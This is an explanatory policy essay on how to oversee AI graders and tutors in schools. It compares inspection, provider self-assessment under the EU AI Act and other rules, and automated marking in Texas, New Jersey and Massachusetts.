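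The sample of 1,000 contains, on average, fewer than two of the wrong marks. Even an inspector who found one could easily dismiss it as an ordinary disagreement between examiners.

Software faults tend to cluster because they come from causes such as a bad update or a badly worded prompt for one question. Suppose the marks cover 20 questions over 25 days, which makes 500 batches of 1,500, one for each question on each day. The inspector takes two marks from each batch, still 1,000 in all. If a fault spoiled 1,400 of the marks in one batch, the inspector would miss it only if both marks came from the 100 sound ones, and the chance of that is less than 0.5 per cent. Two bad marks from the same batch also stand out, so the inspector can check another fifty from that batch.

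The gain depends on how closely the batches match the pattern of the fault. If the 1,400 wrong marks all fall on one day but are spread evenly over its 20 questions, the inspector has 40 marks from that day, of which about one in 21 will be wrong, and the risk of missing them all is back to 15 per cent. Correctly guessing the source of the fault helps more. Suppose the wrong marks all belong to 7,500 essays that pupils dictated to speech-recognition software. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those essays. An inspector who suspected the software and reserved 100 of the 1,000 places for dictated essays would almost certainly find the fault. Logs and complaints are useful partly because inspectors can use them to decide where to look.

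An examination board that already has people re-mark a random tenth of its machine-marked answers has a much larger sample. Of 750,000 marks, that tenth would include about 140 of the wrong ones. The inspector may then do best to obtain the board's comparisons and check how it chose the sample and what it did when the human and machine marks differed.

### Why one approval is not enough

An inspection covers only the version of the system that was inspected. Biranchi Poudyal, a researcher in AI governance at Charles Darwin University, argues for repeat approvals in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, published in Internet Policy Review in November 2026. Poudyal imagines a university that approves a tool to help lecturers write feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm" and nobody has bought anything new, but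 the tool now influences who passes. The University of Sydney allows approved AI in feedback but prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment, so such an update would turn a permitted tool into a prohibited one there.

Poudyal would require academics to reconsider their approval of a tool when it moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct cases changes, or when an update moves the human check to a later stage. Whoever has authority over assessment would decide, using evidence from technical and purchasing staff. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a fresh assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

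These triggers concern what the tool is for and who supervises it, so they could miss an update that quietly makes the marking harsher without changing the tool's purpose. A Utah bill, *Educational Technology Regulatory Sandbox* (Utah Legislature, 2026), had broader triggers. It would have allowed schools to try AI products in supervised pilots, each followed by an independent evaluation. Providers would have had to repeat their safety tests after any material change or new feature, and at least once a year in longer pilots. But the provider is usually the first to know whether a change is material, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not know that anything has changed.

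A standing test would reduce that dependence. The inspector could keep 400 scripts with agreed marks, hidden from the provider, and run them through the grader every month. If a script's mark typically moves by two points between runs, chance would shift the average of all 400 by only about 0.1 points, so a fall of half a point in the average would be a clear warning. The test would not catch a fault that affects a handful of pupils, but it is easy to repeat and would let the inspector save full reviews for updates that change the marks or the tool's purpose. Requiring full approval for every update could discourage providers from fixing known errors.

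### Cost, delay and small firms

The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that Utah's bill would cost the state $830,300 a year plus a one-off $71,600, which is less than a third of what Los Angeles paid for one chatbot. The sum covers the state's part in the whole scheme, so it does not show what a single inspection would cost. The education committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed the bill with no votes against, but sent it on to compete with other spending because of its fiscal impact. The bill failed two days later, according to LegiScan's *UT SB0322* (2026), though cost may not have been the only reason.

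Delay is a more serious objection. Under the plan from Brookings, a product would begin with a small pilot and an 8-to-12-week audit by an independent evaluator, then go to perhaps 5 per cent of pupils for a second review. A whole district could use it only after two good results, typically 30 months after the start. Pupils who would have gained from a good tutor would go without it for more than two school years, and the version they finally get may run on a different model from the one that passed. Inspectors can check graders faster, by running last year's scripts through them and comparing the results with examiners' marks, which puts no pupil's grade at risk. A wait of several terms makes more sense for products whose effects on learning take that long to appear.

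Inspection also favours large companies. If a review costs, say, $50,000, a publisher with two million pupils pays 2.5 cents per pupil, while a start-up with 5,000 pupils pays $10. Public money could cover the fee, and inspectors could share results. Utah's bill would have let a second district rely on the first district's safety tests and get an answer within 15 days, provided the product had not materially changed. These measures narrow the gap, but a small company would still have to spare staff to answer an inspector's questions.

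### New York's audit law for hiring software

Critics also say that compulsory audits turn into paperwork, and they can cite New York City's Local Law 144. The law, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how the software treats each sex and racial group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

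Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether its software meets this test, and outsiders cannot check. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such software, considers it exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe the public's inability to tell which is true. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

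Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors. Those who knew the law's origins said that software companies and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition. Auditors struggled to get data because the law bound employers but not the software makers. One said it would be very easy to pick out the rows of data that gave excellent results. Some employers had another department do early audits, on the theory that it counted as independent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the trouble to the rules, which leave auditors to decide what access to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

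The published audits varied in quality. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central register. Some audits used invented data, including at least one that used scores from a random number generator. In 83 per cent, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a product had changed from one year's audit to the next. Some audits did report unfavourable results, with 53 per cent showing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published results may be better than the unpublished ones.

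Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the first two years and called the system "ineffective" in December 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible ones. The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

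A law for schools could easily repeat the mistake over coverage. If it applied only to software with a decisive influence on grades, a school could say that its teachers decide, and Oklahoma's "primary basis" wording already leaves room for that answer. Covering any software that produces a mark for a credential, regardless of who confirms the mark, would be safer. The software provider should have to give inspectors access, since a school has even less power than a large employer to get data from a software company. The law would also need to state what happens after a bad result, such as rescoring the affected scripts or suspending the grading software.

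In other ways, education is easier to inspect than hiring. An examiner can re-mark a script, but nobody can find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Ofqual already knows every organisation that awards regulated qualifications in England, so an examination board could not escape notice through null compliance, as a New York employer can. Classroom grading would be much harder to track because it is spread over thousands of schools.

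Supporters of inspection can fairly add that Local Law 144 was never a test of what they propose. Its auditors worked for the employers they audited and had no power to publish their findings or act on them. Critics can answer that lobbying would weaken a school law too, and that legislators may pass something closer to New York's law than to what supporters want. How much inspectors can find depends heavily on who employs them. Another public body's own staff found the 17 possible problems when they rechecked the same 32 audits, almost two and a half years after the law took effect.

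## The case for self-assessment by providers under legal duties

A government without enough inspectors for every AI tutor and grader can still regulate these systems through self-assessment. Under this middle position, the law sets duties according to how much harm a system could do, and each provider checks its own product against them. Public authorities handle complaints, demand documents and fine companies that break the rules. Manufacturers already sell most toys and household electronics in the European Union on this basis.

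### Why let the maker check its own product

Supporters first point to the shortage of qualified inspectors. In an invented example, a country's schools use 500 AI products and each audit takes two specialists ten weeks. A pair working 45 weeks a year would average 4.5 audits, so auditing every product once a year would take about 220 specialists. If every product also changed materially twice a year and each change required a full new audit, the country would need about 670. Quick tests on hidden scripts would reduce that number, but inspectors would still have to understand both machine learning and examining, and AI companies would compete to hire them.

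The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the digital omnibus, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The Act relies mostly on self-assessment, and the EU would have struggled even more to prepare for compulsory outside inspection.

Self-assessment is also faster than outside inspection. A provider can test a new version overnight, while an inspector has to fit it into a queue. It is more proportionate too, since a vocabulary quiz needs less scrutiny than a grader of school-leaving examinations.

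Opponents reply that self-assessment lets companies judge their own products. A company that has spent two years building a grader will be reluctant to conclude that it marks some pupils unfairly. In the EDDS Institute's British audits, providers typically had policies but could not show that the controls worked, which suggests that paperwork alone is weak protection. However, those audits do not show how the same companies would behave if a false declaration could cost them millions. Under the AI Act, a company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

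### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act bans a few uses, including most software that infers pupils' emotions, and imposes detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, known as Annex III. In education, the list covers software intended to decide admission or assign people to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests.

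The Act covers software that evaluates learning outcomes, even if the results are used only "to steer the learning process". An adaptive exercise program that estimates a pupil's mastery of fractions and then chooses the next exercise seems to fit this description, although it never awards a mark. The Act may therefore treat some AI tutors as strictly as examination graders, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from proportion.

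Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

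A tool that gives feedback but no grades probably qualifies for the exemption if it only corrects the grammar of comments a teacher has already written, because it improves completed human work. If the tool reads the essay and writes the comments itself, its provider would have to argue that it merely prepares for the teacher's assessment. That argument is plausible if the teacher grades the essay first, but less so if the teacher reads "the argument lacks evidence" before choosing a grade, because the comment could influence the grade as much as a suggested score would. The provider would probably lose the exemption if the tool also kept a record of each pupil's weaknesses over the year, since that looks like profiling.

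A tool that proposes a grade has a much weaker claim to exemption, even if its provider says that the teacher makes the decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a person is not enough, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting the grader into one module that scores each criterion and another that adds up the scores, because the draft treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision. Software that checks examiners' finished marks for inconsistency is a better candidate for exemption, provided that a person properly reviews what it flags.

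The Act required the European Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

Until an authority intervenes, the provider decides whether its product is exempt. This resembles the weakness in New York's hiring law, which let employers decide whether their own software was covered. The European version is less opaque, because a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission wanted to use the omnibus to abolish this registration but did not succeed. The omnibus did remove two items from the entry, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Authorities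 can still ask for the full reasoning, but the public sees only which exemption the provider claimed. A provider that believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether registers nothing, so a missing entry is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

### How a provider assesses its own grader

If the provider accepts that its grader is high-risk, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider carries out the whole assessment. It first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the grader satisfies the rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the grader once on sale match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity,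 adds the CE mark and registers the product.

No outside assessor takes part. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessment, and the omnibus's list of specialisms for official assessors does not include education. A provider can still hire an auditor, but the audit would have no formal status under the Act.

The quality of a self-assessment depends heavily on what the provider must prove. The Act sets no maximum error for a grader. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to state which measures it used. Suppose a grader matches the examiner's mark exactly on 45 per cent of essays and comes within two marks on 90 per cent. The provider could truthfully advertise either figure. Technical standards could specify which measure to use, but their delay was one reason the rules were postponed. Without a standard specific to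 marking, two honest providers could hold their graders to very different tests.

Article 43 also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and here too the provider is normally the first to judge whether a change is substantial. In Poudyal's hypothetical case, an update lets a feedback tool propose grades. If the tool was exempt before, the update would make it high-risk for the first time, and the provider's main duty would be to complete a full first assessment rather than a reassessment.

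The university may have to do that assessment instead. As Poudyal notes in Internet Policy Review, Article 25 makes a deployer a provider if the deployer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A university that sets up a general chatbot to grade dissertations could become responsible for documentation and testing that it has no means to carry out. The omnibus lists the help the original company must give, including documentation, known failures and access for testing, and adds fines for refusing. But the company owes no such help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so general AI companies have an obvious incentive to include that restriction in their terms.

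### What schools and examination boards must do

Article 14 requires the provider to build in the means to override an output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to the temptation to rely on it automatically. Article 26 places other duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the grader. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them.

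In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a study of Estonian examination essays, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Act rules out fully automated marking of high-stakes examinations without meaningful human control, and they expect trained assessors to remain responsible for final scores. That is good practice, but it goes further than Article 14, which requires that someone be able to intervene, not that someone decide every mark. An examination board might satisfy Article 14 by having qualified staff monitor the results and correct anomalies, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still prohibit this.

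The deployer must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would cover most appeals, but if Leila's board kept the logs only that long, an auditor checking her history mark two years later would find no logs. The board could hardly claim that six months suits a diploma that employers may consult for decades, but under the Act the board makes that judgement first.

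Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. Leila's board would have to describe how it will use the grader, which pupils the grader will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how pupils can complain. The board would send the results to the national authority. The assessment could make the board consider pupils who are dyslexic or learned the language late before the first script arrives. However, the board writes the assessment itself, and the Act does not require the authority to approve it before marking begins.

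Article 86 would give Leila the right to ask the board for a clear explanation of a decision based on the grader's output, covering the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The board might tell her that the grader proposed 14 and that an examiner confirmed it after reading the essay. If no examiner had read it, the explanation should show that, which could help her appeal. But Article 86 gives her no right to a new mark, and a prompted language model cannot reliably explain why it proposed 14.

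She can also complain to the authority. Complaints work well when people can recognise the harm, as when a tutor insults a child, but a pupil who loses two marks to a hidden bias will not know to complain. For grading, the middle position therefore depends heavily on providers or authorities looking for such patterns without waiting for a complaint. The Act allows authorities to demand documents and data, but they need staff who can read them, so the shortage of experts is a problem here too.

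### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those in education. The new date covers the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, whose date did not change. But that right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them does not yet apply, so a pupil would probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

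Karjus and colleagues report that Estonia plans to introduce a computer-based examination at the end of basic school in 2027. If Estonia used AI to help mark that summer's essays, the high-risk rules would not yet apply.

A system lawfully put on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can go on selling copies of the same model. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A grader first sold in November 2027 could therefore mark a state examination board's scripts in the summers of 2028, 2029 and 2030 before the rules applied to it, while a private college could use the unchanged product indefinitely.

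Such a grace period makes sense because schools would otherwise have to drop working products overnight. But it also encourages providers to rush products to market before the deadline and then avoid improvements that might count as significant changes. Much depends on how authorities treat changes to language models. Replacing the model behind a grader looks like a significant change, but rewriting a few lines of its prompt could alter thousands of marks without looking like a redesign.

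The adopted text leaves the list of high-risk uses in education unchanged but lightens several duties. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. This matters less for the people who oversee a high-risk grader, because Article 26 will still require them to be competent. A school can complete parts of its rights assessment by referring to its existing data protection assessment. Simplified paperwork, previously for small companies, now extends to somewhat larger ones, which should help many education firms. None of these changes alone looks serious, but a school that refers to a poor data protection assessment will carry its gaps into the rights assessment.

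Examination boards and schools that use high-risk systems may now, under strict conditions, process sensitive data, such as pupils' ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers. The change could improve the checking of graders, because a board can now test whether its grader is harsher on disabled pupils instead of relying on the provider's assurances, although the omnibus does not require it to do so.

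### England's standards for generative AI products

England has taken a softer approach. The Department for Education published its product safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025, then expanded them and renamed them standards in January 2026. They ask suppliers to filter harmful content, monitor use and alert staff to concerns, protect personal data and pupils' intellectual property, and test new versions before release. The 2026 additions cover pupils' mental health and their cognitive, social and emotional development, including the risks that pupils will rely on the product instead of thinking for themselves or that it will manipulate them.

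These standards are guidance, and the department does not license products against them. Suppliers judge their own compliance, and schools are supposed to ask them for evidence. The statutory safeguarding guidance that schools must follow refers to the standards. This gives schools a reason to take them seriously, but it does not make suppliers liable for falling short. The standards also suit tutors better than graders. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would clearly breach them, but a grader could meet nearly all of them and still award the wrong marks. Ofqual's conditions, which bind examination boards directly, matter far more for marks that count towards qualifications in England.

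The EDDS Institute did its audits while the first version was in place. The audits suggest that guidance can get companies to write the right documents without getting them to do the work. They do not show whether the standards made any products safer.

### Contracts in place of a law

In the United States, which has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, the American Federation of Teachers has tried to create duties by contract. The union runs the National Academy for AI Instruction, whose *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets out ten principles. These mostly concern pupils' data but also cover human oversight, security, equal treatment and new features. Microsoft signed the agreement in September 2026. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2 December) that Anthropic has since adopted the standard.

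The standard protects a school district only if the district adds it to its own contract. K-12 Dive reports that districts can do so without renegotiating their existing agreements with Microsoft. They can then end the contract over a serious breach that the company fails to correct, and can seek damages. This is a real improvement on a voluntary pledge. But Keierleber reports that only about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest by December. The standard also doesn't bind companies that have not signed it, and Google, the leading supplier of educational technology to American schools, is not among the adopters that Keierleber names.

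The agreement is weaker on grading than AFT's announcement, which said it ensures AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight". The principle forbids covered systems from making decisions "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval", so a system that lets a teacher review its grades may comply even if no teacher does. The explicit ban on automated grading without human review is an instruction the academy promises to give teachers, and Microsoft does not commit to stopping its products from being used that way.

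The standard also excludes general-purpose products not designed primarily for education, even if schools license them. A teacher who pastes essays into an ordinary office assistant and asks for marks may therefore fall outside it. Uploading the essays can also cause legal trouble. According to Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who uploaded pupils' work to its product for teachers might breach federal law on educational records unless their district had approved.

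The standard requires some outside checking. Providers must hold, or be working towards, independent certificates for security, privacy and the management of AI. Microsoft does not yet have the AI management certificate and aims to get it by the end of 2027, which suggests that outside assessment is slow even for one of the world's richest companies. None of these certificates would show whether a grader's marks are accurate. A better check is the study of fairness and accessibility that each provider must fund within 12 months. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, who control the methods and publication, and the company cannot edit or delay the findings. If the researchers chose to study grading, they could do much of an independent inspector's job. However, only the union and its academy can enforce this promise, so a district could not sue if the study never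 appeared.

The academy is also an awkward enforcer. It is a five-year, $23 million partnership between the union and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it would have to discipline the companies that help pay for it. It can expel a provider and announce the expulsion, but it must first give the provider time to correct the breach and cannot expel it merely because the repairs are unfinished. A provider can leave with 60 days' notice, though some obligations, such as the ban on training AI models with pupils' data, continue indefinitely. The union does answer to its members, who would quickly notice if it ignored a breach that affected their classrooms.

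Sparks points out that the standard still lets companies use de-identified data to improve their products, and that AI models can sometimes identify people in such data by combining scattered details. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for a moratorium, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address the effects of AI on learning and well-being. Her criticism is fair on learning, since nothing in the standard requires a product to teach well, but it is too dismissive of the data protections, which go well beyond what many schools could negotiate alone.

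Josh Golin, who leads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objects to the whole approach. Common Dreams quotes Golin as saying the agreement "places an unfair burden on schools". Golin wants laws that state attorneys general can enforce and that let individuals sue. The objection is strongest for grades. Under the contract, a district must discover and prove a breach and pay its own lawyers to take on one of the largest companies in the world, and a pupil with a wrong grade has no claim under the standard. An attorney general could act for every district in a state at once.

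## The case for letting tested systems mark on their own

Some people conclude that a universal human veto adds more cost than protection, because an inspector can find a grader's faults, and an attorney general can sue over them, whether or not a teacher approved its marks. They would let a grader that has passed its tests issue most marks without anyone reading the scripts, while people mark the answers that are difficult for it, re-mark a sample and decide appeals. Several American states already mark their school tests roughly this way, with some serious mistakes.

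### Consistency, cost and correction

Human markers often disagree. In New Jersey's spring 2024 tests, supervisors checked markers by hiding one expert-scored script for every 25 live ones. English markers could continue if they matched the experts exactly on just 65 per cent of these scripts, provided that 96 per cent of their scores were within one point. New Meridian's technical report on the tests (2025) also describes "scorer drift", in which markers begin to judge essays against one another instead of against the training examples. An ordinary essay may then lose marks because it follows three good ones. Markers also get tired, whereas an unaltered scoring engine gives the same essay the same mark at any hour.

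But a consistent engine can apply a strange rule to everyone. The Texas engine awards the total that its two models make most probable. Suppose both models give an essay's ideas a 60 per cent chance of the top score, 3, and a 40 per cent chance of a 2. The chance of a total of 6 is 0.6 times 0.6, or 36 per cent, but the chance of a 5 is 48 per cent, because the 2 could come from either model. The engine therefore always gives such an essay a 5, even though both models rate a 3 as the most likely score. Two human readers with the same leanings would give it a 6 about a third of the time.

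This rule may have affected the spring 2026 results. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a teachers' association, reports that no Texas third-grader scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the essay and about half scored zero. But people mark at least a quarter of the answers, and their scores are final, so human readers apparently gave no 9s or 10s either. The question or the mark scheme may have been too hard for eight- and nine-year-olds. Cave wants experts, teachers and policymakers to investigate, which seems a better remedy than requiring a person to approve each zero.

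Cost is the most practical argument. Texas redesigned its tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers, The Texas Tribune reported the following spring. The state expected automated scoring to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to cut the number of temporary markers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. The state education agency told The Austin Chronicle that the net saving from 2023 to 2024 was about $9.8 million. That is roughly a dollar for each of the 9.7 million answers in the spring 2024 reading tests, and less if other subjects are included. A parent might think a dollar is a modest price for having a person read a child's essay.

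A state that had to pay human readers might set fewer essays. Jose Rios, who directs student assessment in Texas, told the Tribune that his agency wanted to keep as many written questions as it could, but scoring them took an enormous amount of time. The agency also says that marking everything by hand would delay the results. Even Sarah Walker, an Austin English teacher who is troubled by the scoring engine, told the Chronicle she would probably rather the state spent the money on classrooms.

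Software also lets an agency correct a fault for everyone at once. Texas says that if its engine stops matching human readers closely enough, the state pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. New Jersey's contractor corrected human marking by removing markers who kept failing its checks and deleting their scores, but it had to identify each poor marker separately. The drawback of relying on one engine is that an unnoticed fault can affect every district in the state.

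Requiring a signature on every mark also uses up examiners' time. Giving each of 100,000 machine-marked essays a 20-second glance and a signature would take about 556 hours. In the same time, examiners who spent five minutes on each essay could re-mark about 6,700 of them, or one in 15, without seeing the machine's scores. The board could use those marks to check whether the engine marked a particular question or group of pupils too harshly. They would not help a pupil outside the sample whose essay the engine had marked wrongly, so this approach needs an appeal that ordinary families can use. Reading every essay carefully would protect that pupil better, but it would take more than 8,000 hours.

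### Whether software is easier to audit than a teacher

Sal Khan, founder of Khan Academy, which makes the AI tutor Khanmigo, argues that AI can be "auditable and accountable" in ways that people evaluating pupils' work often are not. An auditor can submit one essay to an AI grader under a hundred different names and compare the marks, but a teacher would recognise the essay the second time. Khan suggests training AI to avoid human biases and then using it as an extra check on teachers, which is a more limited role than marking alone.

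Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, quotes Khan's claim and answers it with a case from Houston. The school district there used a company's algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and relied on those estimates when it dismissed teachers and set merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated them. The teachers won in court, but only about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

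The Houston case shows that a system nobody may examine is no easier to audit than a teacher, although Houston's algorithm judged teachers rather than essays, and a state can insist on access when it buys a grader. Kun's definition of accountability also requires that outsiders can discuss what they find and impose a sanction, which in marking would have to fall on the examination board or the provider. Khan's argument therefore works best alongside outside inspection. The argument is weaker for prompted language models, which may give the same essay a different mark each time an auditor runs them.

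### Machine marking in Texas and New Jersey

Texas uses its engine only for the English-language tests, and people mark everything in the Spanish-language ones. The state requires the engine to agree with human readers as often as they agree with one another. On a random sample of short answers in 2024, the engine matched the human score 87 per cent of the time and two readers matched each other 85 per cent of the time, according to the Texas Education Agency. On short answers with low confidence values, the engine's rate fell to 73 per cent, against 79 per cent for two readers. These figures support sending the doubtful answers to people but give little reason to send all the others.

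New Jersey has relied on machines even more. According to New Meridian's report, automated scoring was the default for essays written online in spring 2024, and the planners expected it to supply about 90 per cent of the final scores. People gave a second score to a tenth of the essays, and any human score counted as the final score. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson confirmed that machines alone had scored about 90 per cent of essays the following year. These included essays in the high school exit examination, so machine marking already affects a credential there.

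The state moved to machine marking gradually. Around 2016, a person and a machine each marked every essay, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. Julie Borst, who organises for the campaign group Save Our Schools New Jersey, says many parents don't know that machines now do most of the marking. Under a new contract that began with the 2026 tests, Cambium, which also supplies the Texas engine, assumes that a quarter of responses will go to people.

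New Jersey's tests of its 2024 marking engine were thorough in some respects. The state mainly required the engine to match experts' scores at least as well as human markers did. But for many questions this comparison was impossible, so the state allowed the engine to agree with a human marker up to 5.25 percentage points less often than two human markers agreed with each other. The state checked how the engine treated groups such as disabled pupils and English learners only after marking had started, because it stored pupils' personal details separately for privacy. If the engine persistently failed a group, officials would consider going back to human marking. Anyone who wants tested systems to mark alone should at least insist that the state finish these checks before it releases any results.

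### The Massachusetts fault

Massachusetts also trains its engine on essays that people have scored. In July 2025 a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that the scores on two essays were off by one and two points. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. The state blamed a temporary technical issue that had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays across 145 districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Its contractor had the affected essays rescored, and the state had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally receive full reports.

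Anyone who had read the third essay would surely have rejected the zero, so the case supports having a person decide every grade. Approving the scores in bulk would have changed nothing. But the correction also shows the advantage of software, because one teacher's complaint led to new scores in 145 districts. Most of those districts had only one or two affected pupils and were unlikely to notice a pattern.

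People were already re-marking a tenth of the essays, which should have turned up some of the wrong ones. But the state says it learned of the fault during the period when schools can question preliminary results. Either the comparisons missed the errors or nobody acted on them, and an inspector could find out which. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking only a tenth of the essays might not be enough. A larger sample would not help if nobody looked into the differences. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the usual worry with automated marking over time is that "people stop checking."

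A simpler safeguard would be to have a person read every response that scores zero. That would have caught the worst error in Lowell, but it would be a much larger job in Texas, where about half of third-graders scored zero on the 2026 essay.

The fault also showed the value of letting schools compare scores with the essays. A family that saw only a total score could not have known anything was wrong.

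### Rescoring in Texas

Dallas has challenged its scores on a much larger scale, sending 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025. Of these, 35 per cent came back with higher scores, compared with about 43 per cent the previous year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At one high school, the district sent 59 tests, of which 22 gained points and seven went from a fail to a pass. One of those seven pupils could stay in a class with the basketball team, and another had room for an extra advanced course.

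Dallas chose which tests to send, so these percentages do not show that the engine gets a third of its scores wrong. The district pays $50 for each score that does not change and nothing for one that rises, so it has good reason to pick answers that look undermarked. Suppose an engine undermarks 2,000 of 100,000 answers. If the district's staff send in 5,000 suspicious ones, including 1,750 of those 2,000, then 35 per cent of the requests will succeed, even though the engine undermarked only 2 per cent of all answers.

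Texas also does not lower scores on review, so ordinary disagreement between markers can raise a score but never reduce it. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human readers gave the same score for an essay's ideas only 49 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the grade, although their averages were close. If readers re-marked essays chosen at random, roughly 20 to 25 per cent would get a higher score for ideas, and about as many would get a lower one. This makes the 35 per cent figure for tests that staff had picked less alarming than it first appears.

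A group of Texas districts had used the rescoring results in a lawsuit against the state's education commissioner, and in July 2025 the court ruled against them. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". He is correct, because the second reader may also be wrong. But this also weakens the state's case for its engine, which rests largely on agreement with human readers. To find out which score is better, several senior examiners would have to mark the disputed essays without knowing where either score came from. An inspector could arrange such a check, which is not part of an appeal. The court relied partly on Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who said the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement, not to the scoring. Ho is well qualified, but he gave evidence for the state and sits on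 the committee that advises it on its tests.

Selection explains the third-grade results less well. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85 per cent received higher scores. In nearly 40 per cent of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Markers do not often differ this much. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human readers were two or more points apart on the ideas in only about 7 per cent of third-grade essays. Dallas may have been very good at finding the exceptions, but somebody should have examined a random sample of third-grade essays to see how many others had the same problem.

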